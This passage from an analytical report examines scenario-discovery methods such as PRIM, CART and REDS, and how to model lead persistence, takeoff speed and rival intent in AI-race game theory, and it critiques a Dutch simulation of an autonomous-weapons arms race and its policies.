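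HHCART(D) did not find the four tilted lines that would have described the rectangle perfectly. Like CART, it chooses each split greedily, and it tries only a few directions each time, so it misses any boundary that runs in another direction.

The comparison covers only two shapes with two inputs each, so some oblique tree might still do well on a simpler boundary like the one in the race example. But the thesis also applies HHCART(D) to a large model of the European Union's energy transition, and the complicated rules it produced there were effectively one-factor rules. An analyst would have had to simplify them to get what PRIM can produce directly.

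### Categories and more than two outcomes

The lenient rules largely stop PRIM from favouring categorical inputs. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also worked on PRIM's restriction to two outcomes, failure and success. A model of an AI race might have three outcomes that matter: the leader stays ahead, the rival overtakes it, or an accident harms both. An analyst can run PRIM once for each outcome, but the boxes may overlap, and then the same conditions seem to lead to two outcomes.

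Their alternative borrows Gini impurity from CART. If I and n are the impurity and the number of runs in the current box, and I′ and n′ the same for the box after a cut, PRIM makes the cut with the highest value of:

(I − I′) / (n − n′)

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tried this on the 286 runs of the world economy model, which Julie Rozenberg and colleagues had earlier sorted into five types of future and a remainder. The new rule found good boxes for two of the types but none for a third. A separate PRIM run had found an excellent box for that third type, in which 21 of the 24 model runs were of the right type. The new rule probably missed it because it gives a high score to any pure box, so the search can pass over the outcome that the analyst most wants to explain. The boxes from separate PRIM runs did not overlap, although that had been a concern. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen call their results inconclusive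 and suggest using separate PRIM runs, the Gini version and CART side by side. Separate runs seem safer for a government that cares most about one outcome, such as an accident.

### Small samples

PRIM can also overfit, so that its box reflects chance patterns in the particular runs as well as the model's behaviour. Arzamasov gives an example with five inputs, only two of which matter. With just 100 runs, nine of them true failures, PRIM put limits on irrelevant inputs because the few failures happened to leave gaps near the edges of those inputs' ranges. PRIM also had to stop when 20 runs were left in the box, so at least 11 of them were not true failures.

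In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) modified PRIM using an idea from random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Their version draws a random sample of the runs and a random subset of the inputs, applies PRIM to them, and repeats this many times. It then keeps every box that no other box beats on both coverage and density. In three cases from earlier studies, it performed better on new data than ordinary PRIM and was less prone to overfitting.

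Arzamasov and Böhm tested the idea more widely and found a smaller benefit. They used 33 test functions, so they knew which inputs mattered, and they measured density on fresh data. They also tried simply tuning the peeling fraction by cross-validation, in which the computer sets aside a fifth of the runs, searches the rest, checks the boxes on the part it set aside, and repeats this for each fifth. These are the averages for 400 runs:

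| Method | Density of the final box | Irrelevant inputs limited |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 0.81 | 2.8 |
| PRIM, tuned | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Random boxes | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| Random boxes, tuned | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| REDS | 0.93 | 0.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning, and random boxes add little. These figures are for the last box on PRIM's path, which analysts rarely choose, so ordinary PRIM probably does less badly in practice.

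Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, points out that PRIM optimises only density, although analysts also want coverage and simplicity. A more thorough search does not seem to help. Bach compared quick searches, including PRIM, with a solver that finds the best possible box for a single score. On 27 datasets, the quick searches did about as well and overfitted less, while the solver took 10 to 100 times longer. Limiting the number of inputs in a box also reduced overfitting, which is a good reason to keep boxes simple even when nobody has to explain them.

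REDS, the best method in the table, is Arzamasov and Böhm's own. It trains a machine-learning model, such as a random forest, on the original runs. The model then predicts success or failure for many new combinations of input values, 100,000 in most of the tests, and PRIM searches these predictions instead of the original runs. In the export controls example, a slice held only 12 or 13 runs after 27 peels. With 100,000 predictions, it would hold about 1,250, so chance would hardly affect which slice PRIM removes.

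REDS replaces sampling noise with the trained model's errors, so it is better only if those errors are smaller than the noise. In one of Arzamasov's tests, with 400 runs and a true failure share of 0.08 in a slice, the typical error fell from about 0.06 to 0.014. But if a random forest misses a small pocket of failures, PRIM will not find that pocket, no matter how many predictions it searches. Analysts who use REDS should therefore check the final box against real runs, preferably new ones.

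The first version of the work, from 2019, estimated that REDS needs about 75 percent fewer runs than PRIM. The 2021 estimate is 50 to 75 percent fewer, depending on the measure. REDS with 400 runs beat tuned PRIM with 800 on density. For consistency, which is how much boxes from different sets of runs overlap, 200 runs were enough. The advantage was larger for models with more inputs.

### Choosing a method

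PRIM with a lenient rule and a tuned peeling fraction is the best starting point for a model of an AI race. Its boxes are easy to explain, and it can handle a label such as rival intent. Ter Horst and colleagues found that few of the proposed improvements had been widely adopted, apart from the lenient rule, which spread because it became the default in the most popular software. Tuning deserves wider use too, since it requires no new model runs.

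CART requires no new runs either, so it makes sense as a check. If it returns a staircase of small boxes across two inputs, the boundary is probably diagonal. The analyst can plot the failures against those two inputs and try adding their difference or ratio as a new column. If the analyst can't find a sensible combination and all the inputs are numeric, PCA-PRIM is worth trying. The case for oblique trees is still weak.

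Whether to use REDS depends on how slow the simulation is. Arzamasov and Böhm estimate that at 400 runs, REDS saves time once a single run takes more than about two seconds. For a simple model of two competing economies, doing more runs would usually be easier. A detailed simulation of many companies and governments could take hours per run, and REDS might then be needed to find a usable box at all.

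Low coverage is another reason to try a second method. In the Dutch study of a race for autonomous weapons, PRIM reached only 25 percent coverage. This could mean that the failures have many separate causes, or that they share a cause that does not fit in a box.

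## How can lead persistence, takeoff speed and rival intent be put into a model?

Coverage can also be low because the modellers did not vary the condition that causes the failures. PRIM and its alternatives search only the inputs that change between runs. If the rival copies at the same speed in every run, no search will show that a policy fails against fast copiers. The modellers therefore first have to turn lead persistence, takeoff speed and rival intent into numbers or labels that a program can change from run to run.

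### How long a lead lasts

The obvious input is the length of the lead in months, but two leads of the same length can last very different times. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the follower two ways to advance. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, a, and copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap, G. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after T months:

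T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader stops. If all the follower's progress comes from its own research, it catches up in six months. If four-fifths of its progress comes from copying at first, it needs about 12 months, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

If the leader keeps moving, the lead may never end. When the leader advances at a steady speed v greater than a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. So it makes sense to vary a and δ separately and to add T to PRIM's data as an extra column, like the one for diagonal boundaries in the race between safety work and a lead.

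### How fast capabilities grow

A model of takeoff needs to let capability affect its own growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give a simple version for when AI does all AI research. Better software amounts to more research labour, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Ideas also get harder to find as the software improves, and β measures this effect. If A is the quality of the software, its growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

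Chan and colleagues use estimates averaged over three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. With the same β but an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, and nine take nine years. The data can't rule out either case, since the 90 percent credible intervals for r in the three fields run from 0.38 to 3.2. That range can serve as the input range for r, but β has to vary too, because it affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down.

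One ratio may not be enough to model takeoff. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth takes off only if two conditions hold, one on gains in efficiency and one on gains in capability. This would suit PRIM, since a region where two inputs are both high is a box. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds generation time, the time each pass around the feedback loop takes. Growth can't run away to infinity unless generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A model without generation time would allow the ninth doubling in the 17-month example to take about two weeks, even though a large training run today can take three months or more.

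A lead of a given length also becomes more valuable as a takeoff proceeds. In Gan's baseline scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists, and half of that progress happens in the last three months.

### What the rival wants

Intent is the hardest of the three to model, because modellers usually don't enter the rival's choice as an input. In a game-theoretic model, they enter payoffs, which are numbers for how much each country values each outcome, and then calculate which action serves the rival best. A search can therefore vary what the rival values and what it believes, but whether the rival races is a result of the model. An analyst who included "rival races" as an input in PRIM's data might learn that a pause fails when the rival races, which is of little use to a government that must choose before it knows what the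 rival will do.

Models can put hostility into payoffs in several ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times the rival's. A country with ψ = 0 cares only about its own capability, and one with ψ = 1 cares only about its lead over the rival. An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), measures enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a competitor values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

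The alternative is a reaction rule, such as "ease off if the other side does" or "race whenever the other side pauses". Rules are easy to explain and PRIM can treat them as categories, but they stay the same when the stakes change. In Gan's model, a paused leader that catches its rival cheating restarts its programme if the chance of catastrophe is moderate. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible. A fixed rule of answering cheating with racing would miss this difference.

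Payoffs are a weak part of the model because nobody can measure them. Gan says that no evidence guides the model's values for survival and strategic control. Modelers can at least start from credible intervals for takeoff speed.

Three recent models show how much depends on these choices. They are small enough to solve with algebra, unlike Sytsma's simulation, so their boundaries are exact.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

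*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to develop AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of developing it is x, which is below one half.

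Accelerating therefore brings an expected reward of:

R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the other country is cautious, accelerating brings the reward R but also creates the danger, a loss of c. If the other is already accelerating, the danger exists anyway, so accelerating brings R with no further loss. When R is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When R is less than c, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the difficulty is coordinating on caution.

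For example, let A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, so that R = 12. With c = 10, the rival accelerates even if it is certain that the other side will hold back. With c = 20, its choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the situation the same way, but their payoffs can also be used to work out what happens when trust varies. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability q should accelerate if R is greater than q × c. With c = 20, it should accelerate unless it is at least 60 percent sure that the other will hold back.

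This shows precisely how an ambitious rival differs from a frightened one. A credible promise of restraint would change only the frightened rival's behaviour. To find this difference, a search has to vary c and q as well as the size of the prize.

In a repeated version, each round passes without AGI arriving with probability p, and the countries receive interim returns while they wait. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when its interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than (R − c)(1 − p)/p. With c = 10, the difference must exceed 0.22 per round if p = 0.9, but 2 per round if p = 0.5, so cooperation is harder when AGI is more likely to arrive soon.

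The value of p affects when AGI is likely to arrive, but p stays constant over time, so the model has no takeoff. Lead persistence is part of A − B. A short-lived lead and a modest prize both make that number small, so a search could not separate their effects. The payoffs can represent intent, but the model gives both countries the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list different payoffs for the two countries and private information as possible extensions, and a study of an unfriendly rival would need at least the different payoffs.

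When c is greater than R, the same inputs support two stable outcomes, so a simulation of the model needs a rule for choosing between them. If the rule always picks the better one, the runs will make negotiation look safer than it is. Making trust an input, like q above, at least lets the search show where the outcome depends on trust.

### When does self-interest favour a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts with two unequal countries, a leader and a laggard. Each either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work, or pauses. A country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence it built, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W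 is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe means a loss of C for both countries, and C can be much greater than 1.

If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. A country that races while the other pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability. With Δ and σ both at 0.1, the leader wins 73 percent of the time if both pause. If only the laggard races, its deficit of 0.1 becomes an advantage of 0.05, and it wins 62 percent of the time.

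The laggard will join the leader's pause if:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Similar formulas cover the leader and the case where the other side races. The table below gives the values of C from all four formulas for σ = 0.1 and W = 1. Setting W = 1 means that losing the race is worth nothing.

| Leader's advantage | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
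|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the countries are level, the outcome depends on trust across a wide range. With a larger lead, that range disappears and is replaced by one in which the leader prefers to pause even though the laggard exploits the pause. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". They conclude that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest if the country fears loss of control enough. They add that such fears are rising, citing open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British, so it is a weak guide to how the Chinese government would weigh C against W.

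The model can vary the size of a lead but not how long it lasts, because the countries choose only once. It also has no takeoff. W and C are good inputs for intent. Both countries share the same values for them, but each country's decision depends only on its own, so an analyst could give the rival different values without changing the formulas.

W is hard to interpret because Roussel and colleagues use it to cover hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed at which victory becomes military power. If a search found that a pause fails when W is high, a government would not know whether to worry about the rival's attitude or about the technology. σ measures how much luck affects which country wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is misleading because one country always wins in their formulas.

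### Racing when each side can see the other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they advance their capability at any time, each choosing a speed between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more advanced company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

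The result depends on λ, the risk of disaster per unit of time while racing. (If the risk grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, λ is the constant risk that would make racing equally costly.) There are two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and a permanent race is not.

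Restraint here means advancing in step with safety. The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth when both companies race instead. If the risk is smaller, both do better by racing. The upper cut-off is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival races on. If the risk is greater, a company does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

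More rivalry can make restraint easier. When β rises to 1.5, each company's progress does more harm to the other, and the lower cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so at a constant risk of 0.4 restraint goes from impossible to stable. In the moratorium model, by contrast, a larger W makes a pause harder. The difference probably comes from what the players can see. Companies that can match each other's moves at once gain no lead by racing, and the more they harm each other, the less they gain from racing together. Countries that choose once, without seeing each other's choices, can hope to get ahead by racing.

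Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new systems secret before deploying them. A company can then build a lead before its rival notices, and if the delay is long enough, restraint breaks down at intermediate levels of risk. A simulation should therefore include how quickly each side can detect and respond to the other's moves. Otherwise, the modeller's assumption about detection could determine whether hostility helps or hurts.

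In this model, the leader can start with a lead of any size, but the rules for how the lead changes are fixed. Neither company can copy the other and both have the same top speed, so a lead lasts until the leader slows down. The speed limit also rules out a takeoff driven by feedback. A search could vary the danger, the progress of safety and the payoffs, though these are also the same for both companies.

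None of the three models contains all three unknowns. Gan's comes closest. It includes copying, feedback and separate payoffs for each country, and could be a starting point for a search.

### A map drawn by hand

Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, published a map of this kind, made without a model, in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They combine the answers into eight worlds and suggest American policies for each.

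| AI progress | Copying | China | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; strictest export controls; manage shared risks with China |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead; slow down for safety; share access with allies |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; strengthen infrastructure; work with China against proliferation |
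| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences; spread American systems abroad |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Sustained research and industrial policy; keep export controls; push adoption |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and shared prosperity; spread systems selectively |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread systems abroad; license or open-source safe versions |
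| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

Of Sullivan and Feldman's policy recommendations, those on export controls vary most from one world to another. They would tighten controls as far as can be enforced in the most dangerous race, and keep them in a slower race where copying is hard. They expect controls to do little good and possibly some harm where AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing. Scenario discovery is meant to find combinations of conditions like this one, under which a policy fails.

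They also point out that if superintelligence is possible and copying is easy, the value of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. The controls are essentially useless if China has its own supply of good chips, but they can still delay China if it relies on theft or on training its models to imitate American ones. These two cases would look the same in a model with a single copying rate.

The three axes are close to lead persistence, takeoff speed and rival intent, with two important differences. The superintelligence axis is about whether AI reaches superintelligence, not how quickly, so a slow climb to superintelligence is not a separate world from a fast one. Racing is something China does, rather than an intent. Sullivan and Feldman expect a China that was not racing to start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and they accept that its choice depends partly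 on how fast AI advances and how hard it is to catch up. The third axis therefore depends partly on the other two and on American policy, so a modeller would calculate it from payoffs.

The eight worlds also cover only the extremes. Sullivan and Feldman suggest using probabilities for the cases in between, but their map can't show how hard copying must be before export controls start to work. A simulation could test their judgement by varying the copying rate continuously and finding where the failures begin.

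### Choosing the failure threshold and the ranges

Even with all the right inputs, the definition of failure and the ranges of the inputs can change the answer. In the moratorium model, for example, the policy could be for the leader to pause and hope that the laggard follows. If Δ and σ are fixed at 0.1 and the laggard's W and C vary, the laggard races when C is less than 3.79W − 1.

If the rival races while the leader pauses, the leader's chance of winning drops from 73 percent to 38 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is 9 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. A government that defines failure as a less than even chance of winning would count every such run as a failure, while one that defines it as a chance of catastrophe above 10 percent would find that the pause never fails. The model can't show which definition is right, so decision-makers have to agree on one, preferably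 before they see the results.

W can only lie between 0 and 1, so its range is easy to set. C has no natural upper limit, since some people think that human extinction would be worse than losing a race by an enormous factor. Under the first definition of failure, the pause fails in 21 percent of runs if C ranges evenly from 0 to 5, but in only 5 percent if it ranges from 0 to 20. The laggard behaves the same way in both cases, yet the wider range makes the policy look four times as safe. It would also leave only about 50 failures in 1,000 runs for PRIM to analyze. A sensible range extends well past the point where the policy starts to succeed, but not so far that nearly all runs are successes.

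The boundary is diagonal, but algebra gives the missing column, which is the ratio (C + 1)/W. C + 1 is how much worse catastrophe is than a safe win, and W is how much worse losing is than a safe win. The laggard races when the ratio is less than 3.79, meaning it thinks catastrophe is less than about 3.8 times as bad as losing. In this model, that ratio is all the leader needs to know about the laggard's intent.

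The ratio depends on inputs that Roussel and colleagues hold fixed, above all the 15 percent chance of catastrophe. They based that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which the median estimate for human extinction is often around 5 percent and an earlier estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent. At 5 percent, the laggard joins the pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 5.8 times as bad as losing. At 31 percent, the threshold falls to 2.3 times. The same input also sets how much speed a country gains by racing. Since a race could be fast without being especially dangerous, or the reverse, an analyst should replace this input with separate ones for danger and speed before searching for the conditions under which a policy fails.

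## What did scenario discovery find in a simulated race for autonomous weapons?

Wilmes built a simulation of a race for autonomous weapons at Delft and TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. The simulation has 66 inputs, far more than the game-theoretic models of an AI race. Wilmes used it to look for the conditions that lead to an arms race and to test six policies. PRIM did poorly at explaining the races and at showing where the most successful policy fails.

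### How the model works

The simulation is a system dynamics model, which tracks quantities that build up and run down over time, with delays and feedback between them. It follows two imaginary nations for 30 years. Nation A is richer, has the stronger military and starts with more and better autonomous systems, such as drones and unmanned ground vehicles. Nation B's economy usually grows faster. Wilmes thinks of A as the Western nation and judges the policies from A's side.

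Each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, with a delay and an error of up to 25 percent either way. It multiplies the estimate by a desired margin of superiority, which rises if the other side has better systems, more personnel or more weapons of other kinds. It then orders enough systems to reach that target, and raises defence spending if its budget is too small. The other nation sees the larger force as a threat to its security and does the same. This loop comes from a 1980s simulation of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

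The new part of the model is weapon quality, which combines technological sophistication with autonomy. Both improve along S-shaped curves whose speed varies from run to run. The nations cannot speed up this progress by spending more, because Wilmes expects civilian demand to drive much of it. AI doesn't speed up its own development either, so the model has no takeoff.

These are some of the ranges from which the computer drew the inputs:

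| Input | Nation A | Nation B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| Yearly GDP growth | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Other military capabilities at the start | 100,000–200,000 | 10,000–150,000 |
| Share of military budget for autonomous systems | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
| Operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Cost per member of staff | $50,000–250,000 | $10,000–100,000 |
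| Time to change the desired margin | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |

### When do the two nations race?

Wilmes counts a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rises by more than 50 percent over five years, so one nation arming alone is enough. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses a stricter definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more nations at once.

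About 40 percent of the 5,000 runs without any policy were races. Both nations drove 79 percent of these races, B alone drove 13 percent, and A alone drove 9 percent. Counting only the races that both nations drove would lower the share to about 32 percent of runs.

Many of these races are implausible. In about two-thirds of them, at least one nation spends more than 46 percent of its GDP on defence, which Wilmes calls extreme. Wilmes keeps these runs because the model is meant to find the conditions for a race, not to predict its cost. But a search for what the races have in common will mostly describe runs with extreme spending. Only about one run in eight is a race that stays below the extreme level, and searching those separately would have been worthwhile.

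PRIM, with a lenient rule and default settings, produced a box with limits on four inputs. In this box, both nations change their desired margin quickly, B starts with a small military, and B somewhat overestimates A's autonomous forces. These conditions plausibly describe a leader and a weak, nervous rival that both react fast. But the box contains only about 25 percent of the roughly 2,000 races, leaving some 1,500 outside it. An appendix describes a similar box with a density of 85 percent, about twice the base rate. The appendix's coverage (below 20 percent) and base rate (30 percent) don't match the main text, so it may describe an earlier set of runs.

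Wilmes also searched for each type of race separately. The results were much the same for two-sided races. For one-sided races, density never exceeded 30 percent, and Wilmes dismissed the boxes as no better than a guess, which seems too harsh. Races driven by B alone make up about 5 percent of all runs, and those driven by A alone about 4 percent, so a density near 30 percent would be at least five times the base rate. Such a box is better than a guess, though its usefulness depends on its coverage.

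Because so many races remained unexplained, Wilmes compared each input's average value in races with its average in the other runs. The comparison confirmed that races are associated with quick reactions and a weak starting position for B. It also showed that in races, A tends to devote more of its budget to autonomous systems, while B's AI tends to improve faster and its systems tend to need fewer staff.

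### Who wins?

Each nation's score is the number of its autonomous systems multiplied by their average effectiveness, and the nation with the higher score in year 30 wins. Without any policy, nation A wins 24 percent of the runs with an arms race and 50 percent of the runs without one. Wilmes concludes that A should avoid arms races and that B should seek them.

The figures don't support that advice. Races tend to happen when B's technology is improving quickly, which also helps B win, so A might have lost the same runs by a wider margin if it had not responded. To find out, Wilmes would have had to repeat each run with the same inputs while A held back, but A doesn't hold back under any of the six policies.

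### Caps and denial

In three of the policies, both nations agree to cap their weapons' autonomy at level 5 on a ten-level scale. At that level, a system carries out its own suggestion only after a human approves it. The cap starts in year 0 under one policy, in year 15 under another, and when either nation reaches level 5 under the third.

The other policies are forms of denial that A uses against B. Quality denial cuts B off from skilled researchers and critical components, such as semiconductors, once B's systems match A's in quality. Funding denial stops B from buying new systems whenever it has caught up in numbers. Combined denial does both. Wilmes ran each policy 1,000 times. The last column of the table below combines the other three.

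| Policy | Runs that are races | Races A wins | Other runs A wins | All runs A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once either nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| Quality denial | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| Funding denial | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
| Combined denial | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

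The thesis's text makes the caps look much worse than its table does, and the table is more reliable. According to the text, A wins at most a third of the time under a cap and loses more races than without a policy. The "third" is the unweighted average of 15 and 50 percent, which would be right only if half of all runs were races. With the proper weights, A wins 40 percent of runs under that cap, the same as with no policy. A also loses a race in only 22 percent of all runs with a cap from the start, compared with 30 percent without a policy.

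Wilmes and van Waas repeat the problem in the journal version. They merge the three caps into one policy, under which 29 percent of runs are races and A wins 12 percent of those. They argue that removing competition on quality "exacerbates arms races", although races fell from 40 to 29 percent of runs. Within this model, that drop would give a government that mainly wanted to avoid a race good reason to agree to an early cap.

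The cap that takes effect only when a nation reaches level 5 does worst. Research is ahead of the weapons in service, so the technology has already passed the limit by the time those weapons reach it. In one run, the cap took effect in year 24, when AI was already good enough for level 7.

### Why a cap can hurt the stronger nation

A wins a smaller share of the races that still happen under a cap. Without a cap, a nation with better systems feels less need to add more. A cap removes that advantage, and once both sides reach level 5 they can compete only on numbers, where B has lower costs. At the midpoints of the ranges, A pays about $790,000 per system for operators and B pays about $55,000. Less autonomous systems also need more operators, so a cap raises staffing costs. Each side then sees the other's extra recruits as a threat, which adds a race for personnel to the race for weapons.

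A cap also discourages racing, since less effective weapons are less threatening. Races become less common under all three caps in the table, which suggests that this effect is the stronger of the two.

### What makes denial work

Combined denial is clearly the best policy for A in this model, but most of the benefit comes from funding denial. Quality denial, the closest match to export controls on chips, barely helps by itself. It reduces races from 40 to 35 percent of runs, and A's overall wins stay about the same, because B can make up for worse systems by buying more of them. Funding denial blocks this, so adding quality denial to it raises A's wins from 66 to 85 percent.

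Funding denial is also the least realistic part. Wilmes suggests that A could spread false stories about B's military building "killer robots" until public opinion forced B's government to cut the funding. Wilmes and van Waas concede that censorship could defeat such a campaign. In the model, the campaign always works, and B cannot buy new systems while it is level with A or ahead. Blocking B's purchases whenever it catches up will almost inevitably lead to fewer wins for B and less spending.

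Some races still happen, and B alone drives 46 percent of them. With less autonomy, B's systems need more people, so B starts recruiting on a large scale and its defence spending jumps. In one run, B overtook A in numbers four times. Each time, A cut off B's funding, B's force shrank, and A restored the funding. B still won because A responded too slowly to the quality of B's systems.

### When B retaliates

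Wilmes also let B use combined denial against A. No run became a race, and A won 97 percent of the runs. A starts ahead, so when each side holds the other back, A usually stays ahead. B won the remaining 3 percent, in which A needed especially many operators and B needed few staff.

This does not show that mutual sabotage is a good policy. The model defines a race as a rapid rise in spending, and both nations are using a policy that blocks spending. The model also leaves out war and any hostility that sabotage might provoke. In reality, quality denial might include A killing B's leading scientists, which Wilmes calls the most brutal way to do it. Wilmes and van Waas accept that the consequences of such disruption could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race.

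### What comparing averages can miss

The next task was to find the conditions under which combined denial fails to prevent an arms race. PRIM's results were inconclusive.

Only about 100 of the 1,000 runs were races, which gave PRIM little data. With 66 inputs, it compares 132 slices at the first step, each with 50 runs and about five races on average. Even if no input affected whether a run became a race, about four of those slices would contain at most one race by chance, and PRIM would remove one of them. More runs would have helped. The failing region may also have a shape that boxes fit badly.

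Wilmes went back to comparing averages. In the races that remained, A started with more autonomous systems, spent more on them, had a faster-growing economy and reacted more quickly. B started with a weaker military, but its technology improved faster and it needed fewer staff. These are reasonable clues, but they can't replace a box because they include no limits. Without limits, a government can't tell how quick a reaction is too quick, and nobody can calculate what share of the failures the clues explain.

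Averages can also hide opposite effects, as the thesis shows. In races that B drives alone, A starts with a very large share of its military budget in autonomous systems and B with a small one. In races that A drives alone, the reverse is true. Grouping both kinds of race together partly cancels out these differences, so an imbalance between the two shares can look unimportant.

The results for A's economic growth are even more confusing. Growth is above average across all races, but in the extreme races, which are two-thirds of the total, it is much lower than in runs without a race. This is possible only if growth is very high in the remaining third. Wilmes and van Waas also list a strong economy in A among the conditions that prevent a race. A government could not tell from these results whether faster growth makes a race more or less likely.

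Monte Carlo filtering is a more careful version of the same comparison. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) describes how it compares the whole distribution of each input between two groups of runs, using a test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. This can detect an input that causes races at both ends of its range, even if its average is the same in both groups.

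Monte Carlo filtering still tests one input at a time. Ratto, Pagano and Young (2007) point out in *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling* that inputs that act through their product or ratio can offset each other, so an input the filtering misses may still matter. Diagonal boundaries are a problem here too. In one of their examples, two inputs range from 0 to 1 and the outcome depends on whether their sum exceeds 1. Each input averages about 0.67 when the sum exceeds 1 and 0.33 when it doesn't, which shows that both inputs matter, but not that their sum decides the outcome. Wilmes could have plotted the most suspicious pairs of inputs, though Ratto and colleagues warn that looking at pairs often fails when more than two inputs interact.

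Wilmes reports no statistical test for the differences, so some of them could also be due to chance. Even if none of the 66 inputs mattered, about three would appear to at the usual 5 percent threshold.

Wilmes also measured the differences in relative terms, which makes inputs whose ranges start near zero look more important. Suppose that races happened whenever an input was in the lower half of its range and never otherwise. The lifetime of A's systems, which ranges from 20 to 30 years, would average 22.5 years in runs with a race and 27.5 in runs without, a difference of 20 percent of the midpoint. For B's operators per system, which range from 0.01 to 2, the difference would be about 100 percent. The second input would look five times as important as the first, although both would matter equally. Dividing each difference by the width of the input's range would remove this bias.

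### Guessed ranges and missing choices

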